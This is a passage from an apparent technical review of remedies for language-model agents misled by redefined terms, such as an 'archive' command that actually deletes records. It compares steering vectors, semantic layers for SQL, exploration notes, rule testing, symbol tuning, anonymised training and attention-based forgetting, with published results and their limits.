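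Using the vector added about 3% to the running time. It raised Qwen2.5-14B's success rate from 17% to 18% on WebArena, a test of tasks on simulated websites, and from 21.6% to 25.2% on airline customer-service tasks. It would probably help little with a misleading command name such as "archive", because the prompt already contains that word. The vector would make the agent more likely to write the word without changing what the agent expects the command to do.

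Instructions take even less effort, but telling models to ignore old values helped only a little, and asking them to reason step by step barely helped with swapped symbols.

### Fixing definitions in software

A semantic layer is a set of business terms, each with a fixed definition. The language model chooses among the terms, and ordinary code translates them into database operations the same way every time.

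*Bounded Semantic Planning and Deterministic Compilation for Reliable Enterprise Text-to-SQL* (Ai, 2026) tested such a system on questions about an insurance company's database. One table links people to policies, and a code shows whether each person holds the policy or sold it. A query that leaves out the code still runs but mixes customers with sales agents. In the semantic layer, "holds" and "sold" are separate links, and the software adds the right code. The model cannot name a table or write any part of the query itself.

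With a semantic layer, the model answered 37 of 38 questions correctly on all three attempts. When the same model wrote queries directly from a description of the database, it did so on 21 questions and gave 29 clearly wrong answers in 114 attempts. With the semantic layer, it gave no clearly wrong answers and refused once, which is much safer than giving a plausible wrong number.

The comparison favours the semantic layer. The direct method did not receive the business definitions, so the experiment does not show how much of the gain came from the definitions and how much from the fixed translation. Ai also developed the software while looking at the test questions, and excluded six other questions after seeing the results. With those six included, the semantic layer scored 38 out of 44 and the direct method scored 22.

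Kim, Khoeurn and Yoon (2026), in *A Semantic-Layer-Mediated Agent for Natural Language to SQL over Heterogeneous Enterprise Databases*, report that an agent with a semantic layer answered 515 of 547 questions correctly. Published systems without such a layer scored between 2% and 31%. The layer translates simple requests, and the agent uses the results to write the final query itself. Kim and colleagues warn that people who improve a layer by checking it against test questions may write the answers into its definitions, so that it scores well on the test but fails on new questions.

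Neither study used misleading names, although confusing a policy's holder with its seller is a related problem. For the changed records system, a semantic layer could offer the terms "keep for auditors" and "destroy permanently" and send each request to the right command. Someone has to write and maintain these definitions, and requests they don't cover must be refused or handled another way. The agent can also still choose the wrong term, and if the layer used "archive" to mean deletion, it would cause the same interference.

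### Exploring before the work starts

An agent can also learn what commands do by trying them before it is given a real task. In Chen and colleagues' second method, a language model invents ten users for each website, such as a newcomer who searches for flights without choosing a date. An agent acts out each role for up to 30 steps and writes down what each action did. Another model removes trivial or repeated notes, and the rest go into the prompt for later tasks.

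Adding notes to the prompt raised GPT-4.1's success rate on tasks that span several websites from 2% to 23%, though there were only 48 such tasks. Results on single sites were mixed. Success rose from 29% to 42% on a Reddit-style forum and from 28% to 31% on maps, but fell by three or four percentage points on a code-hosting site, a shop and the shop's administration pages. Chen and colleagues suggest that the notes add little when a site works as expected and that the longer prompt may hurt performance.

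The reported overall score rose from 30% to 35%, but weighting the site scores by the number of tasks gives a rise of only about 34% to 35%. The evidence for exploration is stronger for GPT-4o mini, which improved from 12% to 18%.

Exploration used about seven million tokens per site, or 7,000 per task if spread over 1,000 later tasks. The websites were unfamiliar but did not have misleading names. An explorer might wrongly note that the "archive" command had stored the account, and the final filter could then throw out the note as trivial.

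Pinductor's block-stacking world shows why exploration has to include actions that distinguish the correct rule from a wrong one. Pushing the gripper against the edge of the row did nothing, but none of the 780 demonstration steps included this action, so a program in which the gripper reappeared on the other side fitted the demonstrations as well as the correct program did. Two of ten runs started with this wrong rule and never corrected it. Three others started with the right rule but replaced it with the wrong one during further practice, and only one recovered. Episodes with a correct program succeeded 95% of the time, while those with the wrong rule earned no reward.

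### Checking rules against outcomes

*EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that keeps testing what it has learned. The agent stores each rule as "if this condition holds and I do this, that will happen". A surprising result can suggest a rule, but the agent cannot use it for planning until the rule has passed separate tests in different episodes and with different objects. The software fixes in advance what would count for or against the rule. Later failures can narrow the rule, suspend it or remove it.

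In one test, an agent in a small grid world must open a locked door and lift a box in the next room. Of the three keys, the red one is misleading because it matches the door's color but does not open it. The blue key opens the door for the first 20 episodes. Then, without the agent being told, the green key opens it instead. Two versions of the test add other surprises. The table shows results before and after the switch for the full system and for the same agent when it cannot use learned rules. Both used Claude Haiku 4.5.

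| Version | Without learned rules | With learned rules |
|---|---|---|
| Box lifts only with the door shut and hands empty | 0%, 0% | 62%, 95% |
| Door needs a second, empty-handed action to open | 2%, 0% | 78%, 82% |
| Easier control version | 48%, 50% | 83%, 78% |

The researchers had used the random layouts from the first two versions during development. On new layouts, the agent succeeded in 69.6% of episodes with learned rules and 1.3% without them. When the researchers shuffled all the colour and room names, the rates were 80.8% and 7.1%, so the rules did not depend on particular names.

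Of the tests of these remedies, this one comes closest to testing misleading cues on an acting agent. But every version included the matching red key, so the results do not show how much harm the cue did. The other hidden requirements could explain most of the failures without learned rules.

The experiments use up actions that the agent could have spent on its task, which probably helps explain the 62% in the first half of the first version. But when the researchers turned the experiments off, the agent did no better than without learned rules. In the changed records system, a rule would have to pass several tests on dummy records, not just one, before it could guide the agent's plans. Wang and colleagues say that experiments with costly or irreversible effects would need risk limits or human approval.

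### Changing the training

Symbol tuning trains a model further on examples with arbitrary labels, so the model has to work out each label's meaning from the prompt. Jerry Wei and colleagues introduced it in 2023, and it raised the Flan-PaLM models' accuracy on flipped labels by roughly 26 to 34 percentage points. It is the only training method here that has been tested directly on misleading labels. However, the test used old models and only classification tasks, and developers need access to a model's weights to use the method.

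Training on anonymised planning problems has given worse results. Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on 40,000 problems from ten planning domains. In one version, they gradually replaced the names of actions and objects with arbitrary codes. If *N* is the number of training examples, the probability of renaming example *i* was

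*p*(*i*) = (*i* − 1) / (*N* − 1),

which rises steadily from 0 to 1.

On new problems from the same domains, this model wrote valid plans 71.4% of the time, against 82.9% for a model trained and tested with normal names. In two domains outside the training data, both scored zero. The effect varied widely by domain. In one maintenance domain the score fell from 98% to 0%, while in Blocksworld it rose from 90% to 100%. The codes changed from problem to problem, so the model had neither consistent nor meaningful names. The method might still help with misleading names, but Belcamino and colleagues did not test them.

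Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, went further and removed most names of people, places and other entities before training models from scratch. One model with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 10 billion tokens, compared with an ordinary model as follows:

| Test | Ordinary training | Anonymised training |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts with no text supplied (LAMA) | 27.3% | 2.1% |
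| Answering from retrieved text (Natural Questions) | 35.7% | 44.9% |
| Using a search tool when one was available | 41% | 56% |
| Answers without support when using the tool | 21.5% | 13.2% |

The anonymised model relied more on the evidence it was given and searched more often, which would be useful in an agent with a manual, but it lost nearly all its stored facts. Software must also anonymise every prompt and restore the names in every answer. More importantly, the method removes names such as "Paris" but leaves ordinary words such as "archive". A model trained this way would still learn that archiving means keeping, so the method addresses only conflicts over facts. Anonymising ordinary words as well would remove much of the language the model needs to learn.

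The sleep-inspired method in *Learning to Forget* targets outdated entries in the prompt. From time to time, an added network looks for stored entries that later ones seem to replace and gives each entry a retention score *r* between 0 and 1. It then adds a bias to the attention that the entry receives:

bias = β ln(*r*).

With β set to 5, an entry with a score of 0.01 gets a bias of about −23, which cuts its relative weight by a factor of about ten billion. An entry with a score of 1 gets no bias. A second version deletes outdated entries or merges them into summaries, much as sleep is thought to weaken some memories and consolidate others.

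In a tiny model with 793,000 parameters, this method reached 99.5% accuracy at an interference depth of 5 and 97.0% at a depth of 10. Five alternatives stayed below 18% at every depth. But full-sized models already handle a few updates well without it, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much they would gain. Using the method would require extra training and changes to the model's software.

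The method has not been tested on misleading names, and it could increase the interference they cause. The usual meaning of "archive" is in the model's weights, so filtering the prompt cannot remove it. If an email used "archive" in its ordinary sense after the manual had redefined it, the network might treat the email as an update and suppress the manual's definition.
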